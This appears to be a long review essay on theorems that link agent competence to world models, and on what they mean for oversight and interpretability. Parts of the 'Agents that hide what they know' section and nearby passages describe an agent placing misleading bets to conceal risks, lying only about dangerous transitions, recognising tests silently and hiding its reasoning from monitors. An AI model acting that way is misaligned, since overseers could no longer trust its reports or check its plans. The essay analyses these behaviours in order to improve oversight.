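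This version assumes that the agent has a model and acts more or less consistently with it, so we can't use it to prove that agents have models. If an agent does have one, we can use this version to work out what the model contains. Its assumptions are still weaker than Savage's in some ways, because the agent can plan imperfectly and we need to know only its first choice for each goal.

We can't tell from one switching point whether the robot has a mistaken belief or a bad habit. It might correctly believe that the button works 30% of the time, but tend to bet on too many successes. We can look for the difference by offering another kind of bet. A robot that plans well and believes the button works 60% of the time should prefer a bet on 17 successes in a row to a bet on 10 failures in a row, but prefer the 10 failures to 18 successes. If the robot also switches there, a single belief explains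 both switching points, while a habit would have to produce the same figure in two quite different bets. The more kinds of bets imply the same figure, the more reason we have to think that the robot relies on a single estimate, though an engineer could still have written a list of choices to match.

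## What the theorems imply for reading an AI system's knowledge

Richens and colleagues see their recovery procedure partly as a safety tool. Some AI systems already solve prediction problems in domains that no one knows how to model, and it is hard for a supervisor to check an agent that understands its environment better than the supervisor does. The goal theorem suggests that the supervisor can get a model of the environment from the agent itself, if the agent is competent enough. The procedure needs only the agent's choices, so it would work even if a company kept the inside of its system secret. The model also gets more accurate as the agent gets better at long sequences of sub-goals. Richens and colleagues point out that this is also when safety problems become important, such as reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

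### Reading choices and reading activations

The usual alternative is to look inside the network. When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict a fact from the activations, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. A sparse autoencoder learns without labels to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, but researchers then have to work out what each feature stands for. They also edit features to test whether the network uses them.

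| Method | What we need | What we get | How it can mislead us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery procedure | The agent's choices for many goals, and a list of states | Transition probabilities | The agent may plan badly or lose bets on purpose |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Usually the current state | The probe may find a mere correlation, or work out the answer itself |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Features without names | We may misinterpret the features |
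| Editing a feature | Activations and a feature to change | Whether behaviour depends on the feature | The edit may disturb something else |

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list among the weaknesses of probes that they need carefully chosen data and detect correlations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given sparse autoencoders lower priority after negative results on practical tasks, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Probes and autoencoders may also need retraining whenever the agent or its environment changes, while the recovery procedure is the same for every agent that meets the theorem's conditions.

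An agent computes its choices from its activations, so anything we can recover from the choices must also be in the activations. Richens and colleagues take this as theoretical support for looking inside networks, since a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model there. We would add, however, that a network computes new activations for each goal, and the activations for a single bet need only contain enough information to place that bet. The whole model may therefore never be present in the activations at one time, and the theorem doesn't specify where to look for it.

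Richens and colleagues think it circular to use such edits as evidence of a world model, because only an agent that already behaves well under interventions will respond sensibly. The objection would be fair if researchers assumed a sensible response, but they normally test for one, and the edit could have no effect or make the agent behave nonsensically. A successful edit also shows which activations carry the information, which we can't learn from the agent's choices.

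### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In the 2022 Othello experiment, Li and colleagues used probes and edits to show that the network represented the board. But a board position is only the current state, so finding it inside a network doesn't show whether the network looks ahead.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent runs its three-layer network three times before each move.

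The researchers guessed that the agent might plan with two facts about each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". They let the agent play 3,000 games, labelled the squares afterwards by what the agent had done, and trained probes to predict the labels from the agent's activations. Each probe was given only the 32 activations at one position in a layer and had 160 parameters, so it could hardly have computed the plan itself. In 1,000 further games, these probes predicted the labels far better than probes given the puzzle instead of the activations.

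Across the whole board, the probes' predictions usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets. In individual games, the paths seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and sometimes the agent dropped a route that didn't work. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the predictions became more accurate.

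To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. In 200 levels the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in another 200 it had to push a box to a target. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction to those at the start of the long route. They compared how often the agent then solved the level by the long route with how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar size.

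| Layer edited | Walking, probe's patterns | Walking, random patterns | Pushing, probe's patterns | Pushing, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, but their success varied from one set to another with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points, compared with at most 2.4 points for the probes' patterns. The evidence is weakest for pushing in layer 1 and very strong for layer 3.

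The researchers also saved copies of the agent during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose activations represented the plans more clearly gained more from extra computing time.

This is good evidence that a model-free agent can learn to plan, which no theorem about choices alone could establish. However, the probes recovered what the agent was going to do, but not a table of what every move would lead to. We couldn't have got such a table from the goal theorem either, because the agent has only one goal, and some pushes are irreversible, so the player can't get from every state to every other. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another game and in another type of network, but left open whether agents in general learn to plan.

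### The cost of asking

To recover a complete model by the goal theorem, we have to ask about every combination of starting state, action and next state. If we halve the range with each question, we need at most seven questions per combination for a bet on 100 attempts, and ten for a bet on 1,000. The 20-state environment in Richens and colleagues' experiment has 2,000 combinations, so bets on 100 attempts would need at most 14,000 questions, which a computer can easily ask.

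The number of combinations grows with the square of the number of states, though. By our calculation, a Sokoban level with 30 open squares has 27,405 ways to place four boxes and 26 remaining squares for the player, or 712,530 states. With four moves, there are about 2 trillion combinations of two states and a move. Asking just one question about each would be impractical, even if we ignored the irreversible pushes.

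We can avoid most of these questions if each move has only one possible result. A goal can name a set of states, so we can ask the agent to bet on which half of the states a move leads into, then split that half in two and repeat. We can identify the result of a move with twenty questions, and cover the whole level with 57 million. But no shortcut like this would be enough for a language model in conversation if we count each possible text as a state, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10⁵⁰ texts of ten pieces.

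An overseer may not need the whole model. If he wants to know how likely an agent thinks it is that a certain command will delete a backup, he only needs to ask about a single transition. Ten questions are enough for bets on 1,000 attempts.

Getting an agent to try to win these bets is harder. The Sokoban agent can't accept new goals, but we could give the bets directly to an agent that accepts goals in linear temporal logic. We could also describe a bet to a language model in words, but its reply would count as a choice only if the model then acted on it and tried to win. The agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment were designed to plan for exactly these goals, so the results don't show whether other trained networks would do the same.

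### Checking plans

Several safety proposals need an accurate model of the environment. With one, an overseer could simulate an agent's plan before approving it, keep the agent from exploring dangerous places, or predict how people would respond to it. Richens and colleagues hope that recovered models could be used where we can't build one ourselves.

These models' weakness on rare events would matter a great deal when we use them to check a plan. Suppose a robot plans to press the reset button 50 times, and each press has a 1% chance of starting a fire, so the plan has about a 40% chance of starting at least one. If we recover the model from bets on 50 presses, even an optimal robot will bet on no fires. We would then estimate the risk per press as zero and approve the plan. With bets on 500 presses, the robot would switch its bet at five fires, and we would correctly estimate the risk as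 1%. To check a plan, we may therefore have to ask about many more attempts than it contains.

Other proposals use causal models to define what it means for an agent to intend, deceive or harm. On one common definition, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This is a counterfactual, so neither theorem gives us enough to calculate it. In the earlier drug example, 25% of patients survive with the drug and 40% survive without it. From these rates alone, we can conclude only that the drug kills between 15% and 40% of all patients who take it. The figure is 40% if everyone who survives with the drug would have died without it.

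### Predicting an agent in a new setting

An overseer may also want to know what an agent will do in a new environment. We could query a policy oracle for this, but usually we have only watched the agent in one or a few environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what we can infer in that case. The paper assumes that the agent acts as if it had a causal model, always makes the decision that is best according to that model, and is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where we watched it.

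In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Of every 100 patients, 40 have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A would cure 20 of these 40, and B would cure all of them. Each treatment would cure 20 of the other 60. The AI then moves to a group of patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Which treatment will it choose?

We can't tell which drug the AI believes would cure more patients. B cures 20 more than A among the 40 patients whose blood pressure was healthy anyway, but no one has seen how the other 60 respond once the drug changes their blood pressure. The AI may believe that A would cure all 60 and B none, so that A cures 80 patients in total and B cures 40. Or it may believe the opposite, so that B cures 100 and A cures 20. Both beliefs fit everything we have observed, so the advantage the AI attributes to B could be anywhere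 from −40 to +80 percentage points.

If 90 of the 100 patients had started with healthy blood pressure, and B cured 40 more of them than A, the other ten couldn't have put A ahead, so we could be sure the AI wouldn't choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of worst-case calculation gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision after a known intervention. Watching the AI in several environments can narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that blood pressure works differently at a new hospital, and not how, no amount of data from the old hospital lets us rule out either treatment.

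The range widens when we relax the assumptions:

| What we assume about the AI | B's possible advantage in the AI's view |
|---|---|
| It is right about the effects of both treatments | −40 to +80 points |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −55 to +88 points |
| It pursues its own measure of health, which is good for at least 90% of patients we count as cured | −64 to +82 points |
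| It pursues a measure with no known connection to cures | −100 to +100 points |

The shift theorem would settle the question about the treatments, because its causal model covers forced changes in blood pressure. But we would need to know what the AI would choose after such changes to recover that model, and those choices are what we wanted to predict.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that we can infer an AI's beliefs about harm within limits, like the 15% to 40% in the drug example. (Their printed formula seems to contain a slip. It gives zero harm for a drug that kills every patient when all of them would have survived without it.) We can infer less about fairness. By their definition, an AI intends to treat a patient fairly if it believes he would have done equally well had he belonged to another group. Suppose 70% of one group recover. The AI might believe that anywhere from none to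 all of that group would have recovered as members of the other group, so we can never conclude from its behaviour that it intends to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair.

### Agents that hide what they know

A world model describes what actions lead to, not which results an agent wants. A robot that wants to protect a machine and one that wants to destroy it may both know exactly how the reset button works. If both try to win bets about the button, they will place the same bets. A recovered model could still help us find out what an agent wants, because inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of the environment to infer a reward from behaviour. But Richens and colleagues note that even with an accurate model, we can determine the reward fully only if we know the best policy in several environments.

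The procedure also depends on the agent trying to win. Suppose a robot knows that the button starts a fire 5% of the time and wants us to think it is safe. It can bet on no fires at every threshold, and we will infer a probability of zero. A robot that knew nothing about fires might place the same bets. We could detect the mistake from the robot's failure rate, but calculating that rate would require the true probability, which we had hoped to learn from the robot.

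We could check some of the answers ourselves. If 5% of a robot's answers are badly wrong and we test 60 transitions chosen at random, we have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad answer. But we can't safely test the most dangerous transitions, and a deceptive robot might lie only about those.

Language models sometimes give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Suppressing a single feature connected with refusal brought accuracy back to 93%, so the model still had the knowledge. The researchers trace the wrong answers to features for harm and refusal, which reduce the network's attention to the correct option. This need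 not involve any plan to mislead, but someone who saw only the answers given after the statements of harmful intent might have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

Activations can also contain signs that a model has recognised a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy turns the description back into an activation. Both are trained to make the reconstructed activation close to the original. Researchers at Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. An overseer could use the same method to see whether an agent treats a bet as a test.

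The method needs no labelled examples, so Richens and colleagues' remark that interpretability methods are at least partly supervised is now out of date. But training rewards a description for helping the other copy rebuild the activation, not directly for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings in other ways.

Another recent method, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a language model represents in its middle layers. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, Anthropic's researchers used it to find that the model's multi-step reasoning relies on a small set of concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses. These methods show which concepts a model is representing at a given moment, whereas the recovery procedure is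 meant to show what would follow from each action.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full account of how neural networks produce their behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), the team's Jack Lindsey explains that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

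One of Anthropic's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Lindsey concludes that monitoring activations directly has become more urgent. The recovery procedure can't replace this monitoring, because a model that hides its reasoning could also choose its bets to mislead us.

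## What the theorems imply for capability and training

### Training without a model

The goal theorem implies that any agent competent at every deep goal has a policy that contains the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, which is true if it means that such an agent's policy must contain a model. But the theorem doesn't rule out producing such an agent through model-free training, because it places no condition on training.

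Model-free training sometimes seems to produce models. Bush and colleagues found that their Sokoban agent had learned to plan, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites evidence of map-like representations in navigation agents trained without an explicit model.

Richens and colleagues also say that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, since no general agent can avoid learning a model. We think this is only partly right, because model-free methods also avoid what the survey *World Models* (2026) calls model bias, the harm done by planning with a faulty model. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts all 100 steps of a plan correctly only 37% of the time. A model-free robot doesn't have to chain predictions like this, even if its policy contains the same information.

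### General ability from simple tasks

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, yet they can do many things that no one specifically trained them to do. Both DeepMind papers suggest an explanation. An agent with a model of its environment can in principle work out a good policy for any goal in it. If a few simple training tasks force the agent to learn that model, the agent has the information it needs for tasks it has never practised.

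The goal theorem supports this as far as information is concerned. In our environment with 10 states and 4 actions, 4,000 bets were enough to recover a rough model, though vastly more goals are possible. But an agent can have the information without being able to use it. Suppose a robot places its bets perfectly, then wanders around the building until it happens to return to the right machine. The bets have no deadline, so it isn't penalized for wandering. We could recover the transition probabilities from its bets and use them to find the quickest route to its charger, but the robot itself might run out of power on the way because nothing in its training taught it to search for short routes.

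A task can also reward an agent for having a model without giving it the data to learn one. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but acknowledge that it will still fail if its data don't determine that model.

Richens and colleagues extend the explanation to evolution. An animal may have to choose correctly between two courses of action on its first attempt, because a mistake could kill it. They suggest that this pressure alone could have produced world models, along with abilities such as imagination and social understanding. If so, we wouldn't need theories that attribute these developments to uncertain food supplies or complex social life. This inference seems much too hasty to us, because the proof requires good choices in a large, systematic set of bets, and no one has shown that animals face anything similar.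 Natural selection could instead equip an animal with good responses to the few choices its ancestors regularly faced.

### Environments that are hard to learn

The goal theorem also implies that if it isn't feasible to learn how an environment works, no training method can guarantee an agent that succeeds at every long sequence of goals there. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world.

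For example, suppose a robot has seen someone press a reset button 20 times, with 6 successes. That result would be mildly surprising whether the button works 15% or 50% of the time, so the robot can't rule out either rate. Now the robot must bet that the next 100 presses will bring either at most 30 successes or more than 30. Betting on more than 30 wins about once in 25,000 tries if the true rate is 15%, and so does betting on at most 30 if the true rate is 50%. Whichever bet the robot takes, its failure rate is above 0.9999 in one of the two cases.

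The robot could learn more by pressing the button itself, but it would have to do so before we offered the bet, because its first action commits it to one side. Richens and colleagues expect that agents in poorly understood environments will need to learn some things this way. How fast they learn depends on how fast they can interact with the world. A program can restart a simulated machine thousands of times a minute, but a robot may have to wait an hour for a real one to cool down.

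Randomness alone doesn't create this problem, because the theorem compares the agent only with the best possible policy. An agent can learn the odds on a roulette wheel, and even the best policy can't predict the next spin.

Many real tasks also allow more mistakes than the bets do. If the robot only has to get the machine running eventually, it can keep pressing the button until the machine starts, without ever knowing how reliable the button is. The limit applies to agents that must be competent at every goal, including goals that fail if the first guess is wrong.

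### What the training data must contain

The shift theorem implies that if a training method reliably produces an agent that adapts to every shift, the training data and any assumptions built into the method must together determine the causal model. Richens and Everitt write that the learning problem "contains a hidden causal discovery problem".

Their example is a classifier that predicts a label Y from features X, where the label causes the features, as infection causes fever in our first example. The original patients' records can't show which causes the other, however many we collect. A classifier trained only on these records therefore isn't guaranteed to do well on the ward where everyone has had a fever-causing injection. It might adapt correctly by luck, or because its designers assumed the right causal direction. Some assumptions about the form of the relationship also let us infer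 the direction from records alone.

Data from other settings can help, even without labels. Suppose another hospital gives its patients a vaccine that prevents three quarters of infections, so 5% of patients are infected instead of 20%. The hospital records fevers but doesn't test for the infection. If infection causes fever, the fever rate there should be 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5%. If fever causes infection, preventing infections won't affect the fever rate, which should still be 24%.

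| What we measure in the new setting | If infection causes fever | If fever causes infection |
|---|---|---|
| Fever rate after the vaccine | 13.5% | 24% |
| Fever rate after the injections | 100% | 100% |
| Infection rate after the injections | 20% | 67% |

Unlabelled records from the ward with the injections would be useless, because everyone there has a fever whether or not they are infected. The records become useful only if someone tests the patients for infection. Varied environments therefore help only if they differ in the right ways and the learner has some idea of what changed.

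An agent that can act can run its own experiments. Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, cite the shift theorem in arguing that robots need causal models. They note that videos are plentiful, while records that include the robot's actions are scarce and expensive. An agent's own experience is especially relevant, though. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that it improves a model's accuracy in the situations that matter for the agent's decisions.

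Gupta and colleagues also say that large models such as GPT-4 learn only at the level of observation. We think this confuses how a model gets its data with what the data describe. A language model only reads, but it may read the report of a trial in which doctors gave the injections and then tested everyone for infection. That report contains the last row of the table, which is the result of an intervention. The model may also read in a textbook that infection causes fever. Zhu similarly notes that the text used to train language models contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences.

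Text can't help with things no one has tried or written about, such as how a particular pump affects a particular tank. A model that has read about an experiment also won't necessarily apply the result elsewhere. Zhu warns that ordinary language training doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long sequences of actions.

### Tests on foundation models

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether foundation models, which are networks trained on a large body of data and then adapted to many tasks, learn coherent world models. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

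The researchers then trained the network further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To find out what law the network's predictions followed, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. None resembled Newton's law, and three didn't include the distance. When the same program was run on the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered the correct law all five times.

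Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force on it at 10 of those times, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the values were forces, the test covered only five solar systems, and these models are now well over a year old.

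In a different test, for the board game Othello, the researchers assigned each board position 0 or 1 at random, trained the Othello transformer further on 100 examples, and looked at its predictions for other sequences of moves. A transformer that represents the game as board positions should usually give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for sequences that lead to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The Othello transformer seemed to group together boards that allow the same next moves, which is enough to predict legal moves.

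These scores don't show that the network had learned little about the board. When the researchers trained both transformers to identify which player had more pieces, the one with Othello training was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better scores on their test also adapt better to new tasks like this, but they report the correlations without their signs. The three we recalculated from the published tables are all negative. The untrained network with the best combined score was among the worst at the new tasks. The test may measure how a network generalizes from a few arbitrary examples rather than how much it has learned about the game.

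### Ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure with the planets. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each, so it had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it never learned this well. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training data so that it would learn to correct small errors.

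What the model learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, its activations encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Johannes Kepler had described the orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by forces.

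This is good evidence that the failure came partly from the design of the network and its data, not from transformers in general. But Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier by giving every sun the same mass, which had varied in the earlier experiment. A network can work out a planet's velocity from two positions, but not the mass of an unfamiliar sun.

The network that fitted ellipses was better at predicting positions far ahead, so accurate predictions didn't depend on representing the force precisely. An intervention might reverse the ranking, such as a collision that knocks a planet onto a new orbit. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions will include positions from the old orbit, while a network that works from forces needs only two positions after the collision. Liu and colleagues expect that a model based on forces would do better in situations unlike its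 training data, but they didn't test this. If they are right, this would be a simple illustration of the shift theorem, because a network could predict familiar orbits without the causal model but would need it to handle interventions.

### Why patchy knowledge can look like competence

Neither theorem applies to the planet experiments, because a network that predicts undisturbed orbits has only one task and doesn't have to adapt to any shifts. Its good predictions and strange force laws are therefore compatible with both theorems.

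The same is true of many agents with high average scores. Suppose an office program has 1,000 commands, and 50 of them account for 99% of uses. An agent knows exactly what those 50 do and nothing about the other 950. If each job takes one command, the agent succeeds at 99% of jobs, and most people would call it highly capable. But it fails the goal theorem's test, which includes goals about the rare commands, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has a complete model.

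Gaps like this cause more failures as jobs get longer. If each job takes 20 commands drawn at random from normal use, the agent succeeds at 0.99²⁰ = 82% of them, and if each takes 100, at 37%. To succeed at 99% of the 100-command jobs, it would have to know the commands behind 99.99% of uses. This is a concrete version of the theorem's claim that deeper goals require a more accurate model.

An experiment could undermine the common belief that any generally capable agent has an accurate world model. The strongest evidence against it would be an agent that succeeds at a wide variety of long tasks, including new ones, and adapts when someone changes its environment, but predicts the results of its actions badly even when it is trying to predict them well. Such an agent would fail at the theorem's bets, so it wouldn't contradict the theorem, but it would show that the abilities people care about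 don't depend on the knowledge needed to win those bets.

A poor world model in an agent that also adapts poorly isn't evidence against the theorems. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes a test of world-model learning in 43 small grid worlds. Participants first explored a world without any reward, then had to fill in missing parts of a scene, notice changes in how the world worked, or make plans. The 517 human participants did better than five leading AI models in every world and at every type of task. The AI models were worse at both predicting and planning. We would expect this if the two abilities go together, but it doesn't show that one depends on the other. The AI models were from 2025, so the gap may no longer exist.

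Researchers have to measure predictions and decisions in the same environment to look for the damaging kind of evidence. *CivWorldBench* (2026) attempts this with eleven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated worlds with several agents. It tests how well the models predict the effects of interventions and whether a world model improves an agent's decisions.

### The debate over explicit models

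Some researchers now cite the goal theorem as a reason to build explicit world models. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team writes that the theorem establishes world models "not merely as useful but as necessary for general-purpose agents". The team argues that language agents lack a general world model and that developers should train one. Richens and colleagues also think their result favours explicitly model-based designs.

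The theorem alone doesn't show that developers should train world models explicitly. If an agent is general in the theorem's sense, its policy already contains the model. If it isn't, the theorem doesn't show whether explicit training is the best way to make it general. One could equally argue that developers should train agents on harder goals and let the model develop on its own.

The Qwen Team's experiments are a better argument for training agents to predict explicitly. The team trained language models to predict how search engines, terminals, phones and other software would respond to an action, using more than 10 million records of interaction. Agents that started from this training did better on seven benchmarks. Training agents inside the simulated software also produced gains beyond those from training in real environments alone. These results show that explicit prediction can help,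 but not that it is necessary.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) gives a practical reason for explicit models. Today's language agents often have partial world models spread across prompts, network weights, databases, tools and control code, which makes the models hard to inspect and update. The theorems don't remove this difficulty. Suppose an agent believes that a command saves a file, but the command deletes the file. We might discover the mistake from the agent's bets, but to correct it we would still have to find where the belief is stored or retrain the agent.

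Zhu's introduction to world models, from October 2026, cites neither theorem but also questions the division between policies and models. Given what has happened so far, the probability that an agent takes a certain action and gets a certain result is

(probability of the action) × (probability of the result, given the action).

The policy gives the probability of each action, and the world model gives the probability of a result given that action. If a robot presses the reset button 80% of the time and the button then works 30% of the time, the probability of a successful press is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A network that learns to predict whole records of actions and results has to learn both probabilities, so one network trained on one objective can be both a policy and a world model.

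Zhu also explains why predicting results might make an agent better at choosing actions. A robot arm's action may consist of only seven numbers, while a camera image can contain hundreds of thousands, so the network has much more to learn from in each example if it must predict the image too. It may not need to predict images once it is in use. Zhu cites Fast-WAM, a robot system that learned to predict both video and actions, and performed competitively even when it chose actions without predicting video. Other recent studies have used general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra to control robots.

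Zhu suggests judging world models partly by how well they support decisions, since a small error about situations the agent often meets can do more harm than a large error about situations that don't matter to it. The goal theorem instead bounds the error for every transition in the environment. An agent that doesn't meet that standard may still know enough for the work people give it.
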